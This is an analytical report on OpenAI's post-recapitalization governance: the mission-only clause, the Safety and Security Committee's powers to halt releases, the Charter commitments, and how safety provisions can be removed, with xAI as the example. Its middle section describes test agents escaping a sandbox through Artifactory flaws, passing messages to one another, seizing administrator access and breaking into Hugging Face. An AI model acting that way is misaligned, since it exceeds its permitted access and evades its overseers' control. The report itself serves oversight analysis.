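The clause bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it does not expressly bar them from considering the company's need for funds. A director could therefore argue that revenue from the model would pay for safety research, and that this serves the mission regardless of its effect on stockholders. A judge might reject this argument as a pretext if the research budget was small and the expected profit large. In a closer case, it would be difficult to tell whether a director cared about funding the mission or about the share price.

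The nonprofit is a stockholder too, so the directors must also ignore how a release would affect the nonprofit's own wealth. They may find this hard, because the nonprofit's warrant pays out only if the company grows enormously. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias release decisions towards speed.

### What counts as a safety issue?

Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the clause's scope includes "all actions and decisions" of the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when they act in that role. If the committee takes up a matter within its authority, the PBC's board cannot treat that matter as purely commercial. The committee therefore has some power to broaden the clause's scope. Wiblin suggested that if its members could define safety and security for themselves, there would be "almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on releases.

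When the committee is not involved, the PBC's directors must decide for themselves whether an issue concerns safety. Releasing a model that might help terrorists clearly does. Lobbying against a safety law is less clear, and Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering it. A business decision can also affect safety indirectly. If the board signs a huge contract for computer chips that it can pay for only by having the next model on sale by spring, the contract will put pressure on the later safety decision about that model.

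Many board decisions combine safety with other questions, such as a product's price and launch date. The clause could mean that when a serious safety issue arises, the board must consider only the mission throughout the decision. But a board could also claim that it had considered only the mission when judging the product safe enough, and was then free to decide the rest on the basis of profit. Fried and Reiter favour the broader reading and expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, so that directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. The narrower reading would leave OpenAI much closer to an ordinary PBC.

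### What the committee may approve or halt

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, not of the PBC. Its members therefore act as directors of a charity, and paragraph 5 requires them to further the mission with loyalty and care. When they review a model, they owe no duty to make money for the PBC's investors.

The committee's authority rests partly on a written consent, a resolution that directors sign without meeting, which the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Under the part that the memorandum quotes, the committee's work includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in both the development and deployment of models.

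Paragraph 9 adds the "effective approval right" that the nonprofit and the PBC were to set out in their contract, because overseeing a practice doesn't by itself include the power to stop it. An approval right normally means that a company must wait for approval before it acts, whereas a right to object lets it go ahead if nobody responds. The word "effective" leaves doubt about which of these applies to OpenAI. The PBC could argue that a committee that can object at any time has approval "in effect", even if nobody asks it to vote.

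The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". This prevents OpenAI from using the reorganisation as an excuse to weaken the committee. But it also ties the right to whatever the committee was doing before October 2025, which outsiders know only roughly. If the committee had reviewed only major releases, the PBC could argue that the committee had no right to approve smaller ones.

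Paragraph 11 is more definite. It confirms that the committee already holds, and will keep, the power to "require mitigation measures", which can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems". "Require" means that the committee can give instructions, not merely advice. It can also impose milder measures, such as more testing or stronger protection against misuse.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can halt a model even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore halt a model that has passed every test if it doubts the tests or notices a danger they don't measure. Without this wording, a manager could have told the committee that its job was only to check the test results.

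These powers are all discretionary. Paragraph 11 specifies no test result, accident or expert warning after which the committee must halt a release, and it sets no deadline for a decision. The sentence about thresholds lets the committee be stricter than the company's policy but does not require it to be as strict. If a model exceeded a threshold and the committee did nothing, paragraph 11 would not stop the release. The company's own policy might stop it, but OpenAI can rewrite that policy.

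The members' duty to the mission narrows this discretion somewhat. A member who believed a model was dangerous and allowed its release to please investors would breach that duty, but a member who honestly believed the model would do more good than harm would not. The committee, which had four members in November 2025, had formally asked for delays twice by May 2026.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or the use of a model inside OpenAI. Pausing a training run could count as a "mitigation measure", and the committee's oversight covers development, but the most drastic measure that paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

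### A chair who sits on only one board

The SSC can restrain the PBC only if some of the SSC's members are willing to disagree with the PBC's directors. Paragraph 10 therefore requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. It names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the chair at the time of the recapitalization. Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer.

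The other three members in November 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sat on the PBC's board. They might approve a plan as PBC directors and then have to judge it again as committee members. The mission-only clause reduces this conflict in principle by requiring them to disregard profit in both roles, but they must still set aside any revenue forecasts they have discussed at PBC board meetings. Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards.

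Paragraph 10 also entitles Kolter to the information that the PBC's board regularly receives and anything else it receives about the safety and security of AI. This keeps the other directors from withholding a safety report from him, but it doesn't help if the company's managers never send the report to the board.

Paragraph 13 also requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research and AI models, free of charge, when the nonprofit needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This power is useful, but the nonprofit needs someone who knows enough to ask the right questions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

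Paragraph 14 required at least one more director to leave the PBC's board, or join only the nonprofit's, within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named anyone. The two new directors it had appointed in July served on both boards.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise, which is unusual for any company, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for proper safety precautions.

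OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but its Charter gives "a typical triggering condition" for the commitment, which is that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That may have seemed remote in 2018, but in August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Time* that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right about the pace, at least one of OpenAI's rivals may well be within two years of AGI too.

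The agreements require little of the PBC regarding the OpenAI Charter. Under paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The sentence expressly requires only publication, though a regulator could argue that OpenAI also promised to follow those principles by describing them this way. The paragraph does not expressly require the PBC to stop competing, to monitor how close its rivals are to building AGI, or to decide in advance which of them it would help.

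It is also unclear whether the paragraph bars OpenAI from changing the OpenAI Charter's text. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, not by date, and does not reproduce it. OpenAI might claim that it could revise the page and keep publishing it at the same address. An attorney general would answer that California had agreed to the document as it stood in October 2025. The question had not arisen by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain found the Charter still online with the commitment in it.

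The podcast's written summary calls the OpenAI Charter "binding", which is too strong. In the interview, Whitmer said he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the PBC's certificate, where it does not appear. The Not For Private Gain statement, which he helped write, makes the same point about the Charter's promise to stop and assist. For that promise to bind the PBC legally, OpenAI would have to put it in the certificate.

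The OpenAI Charter also includes the statement "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that so broad a duty can constrain anyone. A fiduciary usually owes a duty to identifiable people, such as a business partner who can complain if the other partner keeps a valuable deal for himself. Humanity cannot bring such a complaint, and people want different things.

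The document may still help people interpret the mission. If the PBC's directors claimed that they had to win the race to AGI no matter what, an attorney general could point out that OpenAI's own published principles describe a case in which it should withdraw. Not For Private Gain argues that paragraph 4 is valuable for this reason. One lawyer in Jennings's office called the OpenAI Charter "one of the key concessions" Delaware obtained. If the Charter mattered that much, it is odd that neither state insisted on putting the promise in the certificate.

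### How Delaware's version differs

The safety provisions of the California memorandum and the Delaware statement match closely. The table pairs their paragraphs using the references in Not For Private Gain's statement and adds the wording of Jennings's public summary where it differs from the California memorandum.

| Subject | California | Delaware | Jennings's summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
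| Identical mission | 3 | 2 | The nonprofit's mission will stay in place "after the recapitalization"; California has "as of the Recapitalization" |
| OpenAI Charter | 4 | 3 | The PBC will be "using the principles"; California requires it to publish them |
| Mission-only clause | 8 | 6 | Covers OpenAI "and its technology" |
| SSC's oversight and approval right | 9 | 7 | Calls the SSC "a critical decision maker"; omits the approval right |
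| SSC's chair | 10 | 8 | No real difference |
| Power to halt releases | 11 | 9 | "Power and authority", where California has "authority" |

The most important difference concerns the OpenAI Charter. A duty to use the principles would apply to the PBC's conduct, while the PBC could meet a duty to publish them by maintaining a web page. But Not For Private Gain describes the commitment in both states' documents as one to publish, so Jennings's summary may overstate Delaware's paragraph 3.

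The Delaware and California mission-only provisions are almost identical. Delaware's paragraph 6, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, refers to the "PBC directors", and California's provision refers to the "PBC Board". Delaware's wording makes it a little clearer that each director must follow the rule, but the certificate is what binds them, and it uses "Board of Directors".

### What OpenAI has not published

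The certificate, the memorandum and the Delaware statement are public. Two other documents that would show how the committee's powers work in practice were not public when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

The contract between the nonprofit and the PBC would show what the "effective approval right" is. It might specify which actions need approval, whether the PBC must wait for it, and what happens if the PBC acts without it. California's attorney general was due to receive a copy, so at least one regulator should know the answers. The board's September 2024 consent would show what powers the committee has beyond the single phrase the memorandum quotes.

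OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues" either, or explained how it interprets the phrase. This leaves unclear the scope of both the directors' duty to consider only the mission and the committee's right to approve what the PBC does. For example, Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A contract to supply AI to the military could easily raise safety issues, but the company could also regard it as a sale to a large customer.

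OpenAI may have reasons to keep some of this private, such as details of the committee's security reviews that could help an attacker. That would justify removing a few passages, but hardly withholding the basic terms of a veto that the company cites as evidence of its good governance. Anthropic filed its trust agreement with its registration statement, and OpenAI may have to do the same with its contract when it goes public, which it plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

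### A better deal than what?

OpenAI describes the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". In its public account, it stresses that the nonprofit remains in control and that the company's mission and commercial success will "advance together". It doesn't mention the mission-only clause, which is meant for cases where the mission and commercial success conflict.

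Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings claimed to have secured "the ongoing primacy of the nonprofit's public safety mission". That is accurate for safety and security issues, but on everything else the PBC's directors may balance the mission against profit. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could put the mission first in any decision.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the plan of December 2024 but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It named the mission-only clause, the power to halt releases and the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board as the main gains. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected.

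The group's greatest regret was about AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence excluded it. The PBC can now sell AGI like any other product. Microsoft's rights last until 2032 and include AGI, which it can commercialise independently of OpenAI. The SSC can still halt a release by OpenAI on safety grounds, but the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI off the market simply because it thinks a commercial product would serve humanity badly.

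Fried and Reiter take the investors' perspective and worry that the nonprofit's directors have too much power. The directors choose their own successors and answer to nobody with money at stake, and their mission is so broad that it is hard to measure whether they are advancing it. They might therefore harm the company without making anyone safer. Fried and Reiter cite Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, which they think was at least partly about safety. The dismissal almost destroyed the company, and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

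That example is weaker than it looks, because the directors' motives remain in dispute and the researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the uncertainty about motives and don't claim to know whether society would be better off without such directors. Their concern is still a useful reminder that a committee too timid to act is not the only danger.

They also think that the new structure is very similar to the old one, which is hard to reconcile with Not For Private Gain's view that the nonprofit lost a great deal. The disagreement is partly about the overlap between the two boards. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also run the PBC's board, so in practice they can still direct the whole business, though legally they do much of this as directors of a company with investors. If the nonprofit appointed a separate board for the PBC, its own directors would keep the powers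 described in the agreements but would no longer make the company's everyday decisions.

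## What can OpenAI's safety committee stop, and how has it used that power?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of an OpenAI model, and its chair has testified that it has twice formally asked for a delay. There is no public evidence that it has stopped a training run or an internal test. That matters because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", happened during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

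### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 to advise it. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, would lead the committee, and that it would make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. Altman was therefore helping to review the safety of products he was responsible for launching.

In September 2024, the board made the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an oversight committee without Altman, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

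The OpenAI Foundation says Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, which would bring it to five members if nobody has left. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He listed "slowing development as necessary" among the steps that AI companies can take on their own. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but it is hard to judge the safety committee this way because it works almost entirely in private.

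### What the committee sees before a release

The SSC becomes involved after OpenAI's staff have tested a new model and the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed it. This group of internal safety leaders assesses what the model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the group's role and distinguishes it from the SSC's board-level oversight.

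Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for each major release. The members also receive regular technical assessments and reports on how models behave after release, and they meet staff from the safety and security teams. They reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model this way in September 2024. The members can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with their concerns. OpenAI set no limit on how long a delay may last and did not say who decides when a concern is resolved, though the committee presumably does.

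At first, the SSC was to exercise this authority "along with the full board", which included Altman. In a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay a release as the committee's own. The recapitalization agreements later that year strengthened it to a power to "require" safety measures.

This procedure has two weaknesses. OpenAI promised briefings on "major" releases without defining the word, so an update that looks minor might never reach the committee. The briefings also come from the company's leaders, who by then have usually spent a lot of money on the model and want to sell it. The meetings with safety staff help with the second problem, because a worried researcher may mention something the leaders left out.

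The SSC also has some say over the rules that OpenAI applies to its models. In 2024, OpenAI planned a single framework with clear criteria for launching a model, which the committee would approve. The committee has a smaller role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy from May 2026 that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Under that policy, OpenAI presents important changes to the SSC "for oversight", with no mention of a vote. The committee could still object under its general powers, but someone would have to decide to start that dispute.

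### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter recalled two times when the members "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, they held up a model by asking questions or wanting more data before their final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

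This sworn evidence is significant. The informal delays may be the more important ones. A committee can ask for another test result without accusing anyone of recklessness, and a manager who expects such questions has a reason to run the test beforehand.

But the testimony leaves out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the committee. In the published passage, Kolter did not identify the models or explain what worried the members, how long the delays lasted, or what OpenAI changed before release. Waiting two months for a better safeguard would show real independence in a way that a routine two-day wait for a missing result does not. He also gave no dates, so both requests may have come before October 2025. In that case, they show how the committee worked under the old structure, not under the agreements with the attorneys general.

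The lack of pushback is hard to interpret too. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee and do as it asks, or the committee may have asked only for things they were willing to give. An expensive demand that the chief executive thought was wrong would help show which is true, but there is no public example of one. Kolter spoke of requests, although the committee can also give orders. As long as the company agrees to every request, we won't know how it would respond to an order.

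Not For Private Gain nevertheless rated OpenAI "compliant" with its commitment on the power to halt releases. That seems fair, because OpenAI had promised that the committee would have this power, and the committee had evidently used something like it.

A more demanding case followed in September. OpenAI decided that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It had never put a model at that level before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, explained that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

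OpenAI released Astra within days. The SSC had the final say over that release, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026). So the committee either approved the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet sold or chose not to stop it. OpenAI had added safeguards, so the committee may have had good reasons, but they are not public. By 10 September, Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his views.

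The committee may also have lacked a written standard for judging Astra's safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because it did not specify safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without making the update. Unless OpenAI finished the update in the last few days before the release, the committee's members had to decide for themselves what safeguards were enough.

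### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own to complete a task. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

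The agents in the sandbox got software packages from a service called Artifactory. Agents also used it to leave messages for one another, and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted for OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run. They advised that stopping it "was not required". | On-call response staff |
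| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. | Incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs. | Not named |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. | Nobody; OpenAI had not noticed |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. | The company |

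OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July crash did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company conceded that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", mainly because the company did not do more once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

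The SSC's known involvement begins on 21 July, after the damage was done. In its disclosure that day, OpenAI (2026) promised a thorough review overseen by the committee and said it was regularly briefing the members on new security controls. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a spokesperson repeated the promise of oversight three days later, when rival executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI also promised to go over the results with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

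None of these statements indicates whether the committee had heard about the message board in May, the alert in June or the crash in July. Not For Private Gain asked about this in September. If a warning seen by one team did not reach the leaders of the incident response, it may well not have reached the committee's members, who are not involved in the company's daily work. The committee's oversight of the review is therefore slightly awkward, because a proper review would examine whether the staff should have told the committee earlier and whether the committee should have asked.

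OpenAI brought in outside organisations to examine how its models behaved, but not how its board acted. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study.

### Could the committee have stopped the tests?

A power to halt releases would not have covered a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. To keep the evaluations closed after the crash, the SSC would have needed the broader wording of its authority, which covers "model development and deployment" and lets it require "mitigation measures".

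That wording seems broad enough to cover this case, because testing a model is part of developing it, and an order to keep the evaluations off until engineers had secured the sandbox would ordinarily count as a mitigation measure. The committee's approval right also covers the company's safety and security actions generally and is not expressly limited to releases.

OpenAI could reply that the agreements allow measures "up to and including" halting a release, and that stopping a training run goes beyond this. The strength of that objection depends on the run. Suspending one set of tests for a week is far less disruptive than withholding a finished product, so it falls well within the limit. Stopping the company's largest training run for months might delay every later model, which makes the objection stronger. OpenAI could also point out that the approval right has to match the committee's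 practice before October 2025, and that the known practice concerned launches.

The SSC could probably have refused to let the cybersecurity evaluations restart on 7 July. Its power to halt frontier training altogether is much less certain. The unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the PBC may settle the question.

Lack of time would have been a bigger obstacle than the wording. On-call staff gave the advice of 27 June, and a committee of part-time directors can't always be available when such advice is given. OpenAI reopened the evaluations three days after the crash, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. To intervene, the committee's members would have had to learn of the crash, understand it and meet over a holiday weekend.

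The committee could do more by setting rules in advance. For example, it could have required staff to stop any test in which an agent escapes its sandbox, and to get the chair's consent before restarting it. OpenAI has since written some rules of its own. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also working out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July. Its published incident response plan assigns these tasks to security, safety and research teams and gives the committee no role.

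A failure in testing can also affect a release. On 19 July, in a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, the committee's members had good reason to ask about the summer's tests before they let Astra go on sale.

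### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI has stopped some of its work for safety reasons twice since the break-in. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company cited the break-in and its finding that Astra presented a Critical risk. The Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that risk level while it worked out further safeguards.

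No public account identifies the person or body that ordered the August pause. OpenAI wrote simply that "we implemented a pause". Two managers, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained it to the press. Both are quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Neither they nor OpenAI, in its account of 26 August, credited the SSC.

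That suggests management made the decision under the company's own policy. It isn't proof, because companies normally speak through their executives, and the committee may have pressed for a pause privately. But OpenAI was under heavy criticism and had a strong reason to say so if its independent safety committee had intervened. It had already cited the committee's oversight in July.

OpenAI lifted the pause in stages. Many jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold pending more evidence that the models were well behaved. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. Restarting a run is as much a safety decision as stopping one, and it is no clearer who decided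 to restart than who decided to pause.

The second pause was broader. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it paused before investigating, as its critics wished it had done in June. Christiano had joined the SSC eleven days before the pause began, but there is no public evidence that he contributed to the decision. It also remains unclear whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it later.

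OpenAI can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its release. If those reviews go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it will see models much earlier than it did under the 2024 procedure, but if they stay with management, it will still see most models only at the end of the process.

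### Whom the committee depends on

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Those safety teams are part of the company that the SSC oversees, and the committee has no known staff of its own. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC. Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his answer was narrower than it sounds. Still, it is odd for the nonprofit's chair to call it a grant-maker when it has a veto over dangerous models.

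A small committee could manage without its own laboratory if it had a few people who know which questions to ask, can read the raw test results and don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. It is unknown whether the Safety and Security Committee has ever used the nonprofit's right to free help from the public benefit corporation.

Without such people, the committee relies on the company's safety teams being stable and willing to speak up, and both were in dispute in 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to three bodies responsible for overseeing safety, including the SSC. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) warned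 that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Whichever account of the dismissals is right, the letter raises a practical problem for the committee. Its members learn about trouble partly from talking with staff, and they will hear less if staff are unsure what they may say and to whom.

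The members' other roles are a further difficulty. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" but thought much would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team there, wanted the committee to be more independent. Both spoke to the news site CalMatters in October 2025 for an article that LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would protect the nonprofit's independence.

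D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform called Poe that is a major customer of OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, he also owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. There is no evidence that these interests have influenced his work on the committee. But delaying a popular model could hurt both Quora and Cerebras, and an outsider choosing members for a safety committee would probably pick someone without these ties.

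### The second director and the annual report

Christiano's appointment on 9 September also gave OpenAI its second nonprofit-only director, more than six weeks before the late-October deadline. He can observe the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote. The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment built on its commitments to the attorneys general and argued that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

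The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum", done at the last minute and perhaps for publicity, since OpenAI was being criticized over the break-in. The complaint about timing is harsh, because it was done six weeks early. The complaint about numbers is stronger, because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now not also on the PBC's board. If the SSC's earlier members all remain, those two hold two of its five seats. The three who also direct the company could then outvote them, Kolter and Christiano, unless the committee's unpublished rules let a minority delay a release.

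Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. He will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, which addresses the conflict of interest between the two roles.

The agreements also require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, weeks before the first was due, and it is unclear whether it has since. People outside OpenAI therefore cannot rely on these reports for an account of the SSC's work.

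Not For Private Gain suggests that the report explain when and how the committee has required safety measures or delayed a model, and what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the break-in. It also suggests including figures for the committee's money and staff, so that outsiders can compare one year with the next. OpenAI could provide most of this without revealing anything useful to a hacker. It could start by giving the date when the committee first heard about the agents' message board.

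## How did xAI drop its benefit-corporation status, and how could the other texts be changed?

A legal power over safety lasts only as long as the text that grants it stays in force. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation little more than a year after its founding, and the press didn't notice for another year. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their main terms harder to change. Anthropic relies mostly on large voting majorities, and OpenAI on the consent of its nonprofit and on notice to California.

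### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI was formed in Nevada as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a page from SilverFlume, the state's online business portal. The Decoder reported that the company, as a benefit corporation (Nevada's equivalent of a Delaware PBC), undertook to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

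Many states' laws define a general public benefit in nearly the same words as this phrase, and any business could adopt it unchanged. It does not mention artificial intelligence or safety. Benefit-corporation status did, however, require xAI to consider the interests of its employees and others it dealt with, have an outsider assess its impact every year, and publish a report.

xAI ended the status in May 2024, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on a report by the business channel CNBC. Musk was suing OpenAI that spring for, as he saw it, abandoning its charitable mission to make money.

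The model law behind most states' benefit-corporation statutes, including Nevada's, requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares to end the status. Those votes are hard to get when a company has many quarrelling investors, but a young company with a dominant founder and a few backers who chose to follow him needs only to collect their signatures.

xAI seems to have made no announcement. Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations in May 2025, a year after the change, and CNBC's report came only that August. Anyone could have ordered the filing from the state, but first they needed a reason to look.

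The change probably had little effect on xAI's legal duties for any particular release, since a court would have struggled to read "a material positive impact" as an obligation to delay a chatbot. Losing the yearly assessment matters more, because it would have given outsiders something to read and criticise while xAI grew into one of the leading developers.

xAI merged with Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX then went public in June and raised $75 billion, as CBS News reported. By the time of these mergers, xAI had no benefit purpose left for a buyer to keep or discard. Even if it had kept one, the purpose would not have bound SpaceX's directors, who answer under SpaceX's own certificate. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares also controls the vote to amend the subsidiary's certificate.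 A safety clause in a subsidiary is therefore only as durable as the parent wants it to be, unless someone else holds a share with a veto.

### Certificates with nothing to remove

Most large AI developers never had such a clause. The certificate of incorporation of Alphabet, Google's parent, uses the standard phrase "any lawful act or activity", which does not commit the company to develop AI safely or to develop AI at all.

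When Google went public in 2004, it displayed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its prospectus. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding. Google could drop or reinterpret it without asking its stockholders.

Alphabet's directors can still hold back a dangerous model under an ordinary certificate of incorporation. The business judgment rule would protect them if they thought a disaster would hurt the company, as they almost certainly would. But nothing in an ordinary certificate stops Alphabet's managers from rewriting its safety policies whenever they like, and they don't need the consent of a trustee or charity.

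### Delaware's default rule

Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds stockholder vote before a company could stop being a PBC. By default, a PBC can now drop its status or reword its purpose clause with the approval of its board and the holders of a majority of its voting shares. A company that wants stronger protection has to write it into its certificate.

Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm that class's special rights. This helps the Trust, the only holder of Anthropic's Class T stock, and OpenAI's nonprofit, which holds OpenAI's Class N stock. But in a 1989 case about Warner Communications, the Court of Chancery decided that this right did not extend to a merger with much the same effect as a harmful amendment. Careful drafters have since required the class's approval for mergers too. A merger also needs the board's approval, so the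 Trust could block one there if its directors hold a majority.

### Anthropic's 2024 rule

The 2024 certificate required much more than the default. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes its "Transfer Approval Threshold", the stockholder vote Anthropic needed to amend the terms of the Class T stock or the amendment rule. Stockholders could meet the threshold in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

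The first route required separate approval from three groups of stockholders. Until November 2025, it took a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock (shares sold to early investors), and a majority of the votes of the other preferred stock. After that date, the threshold rose to 75% for the founders and the other preferred stock, and fell to half for the Series A.

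The second route required 75% of all general votes, counted together rather than by group and excluding the Trust's own. The threshold rose to 85% in November 2025.

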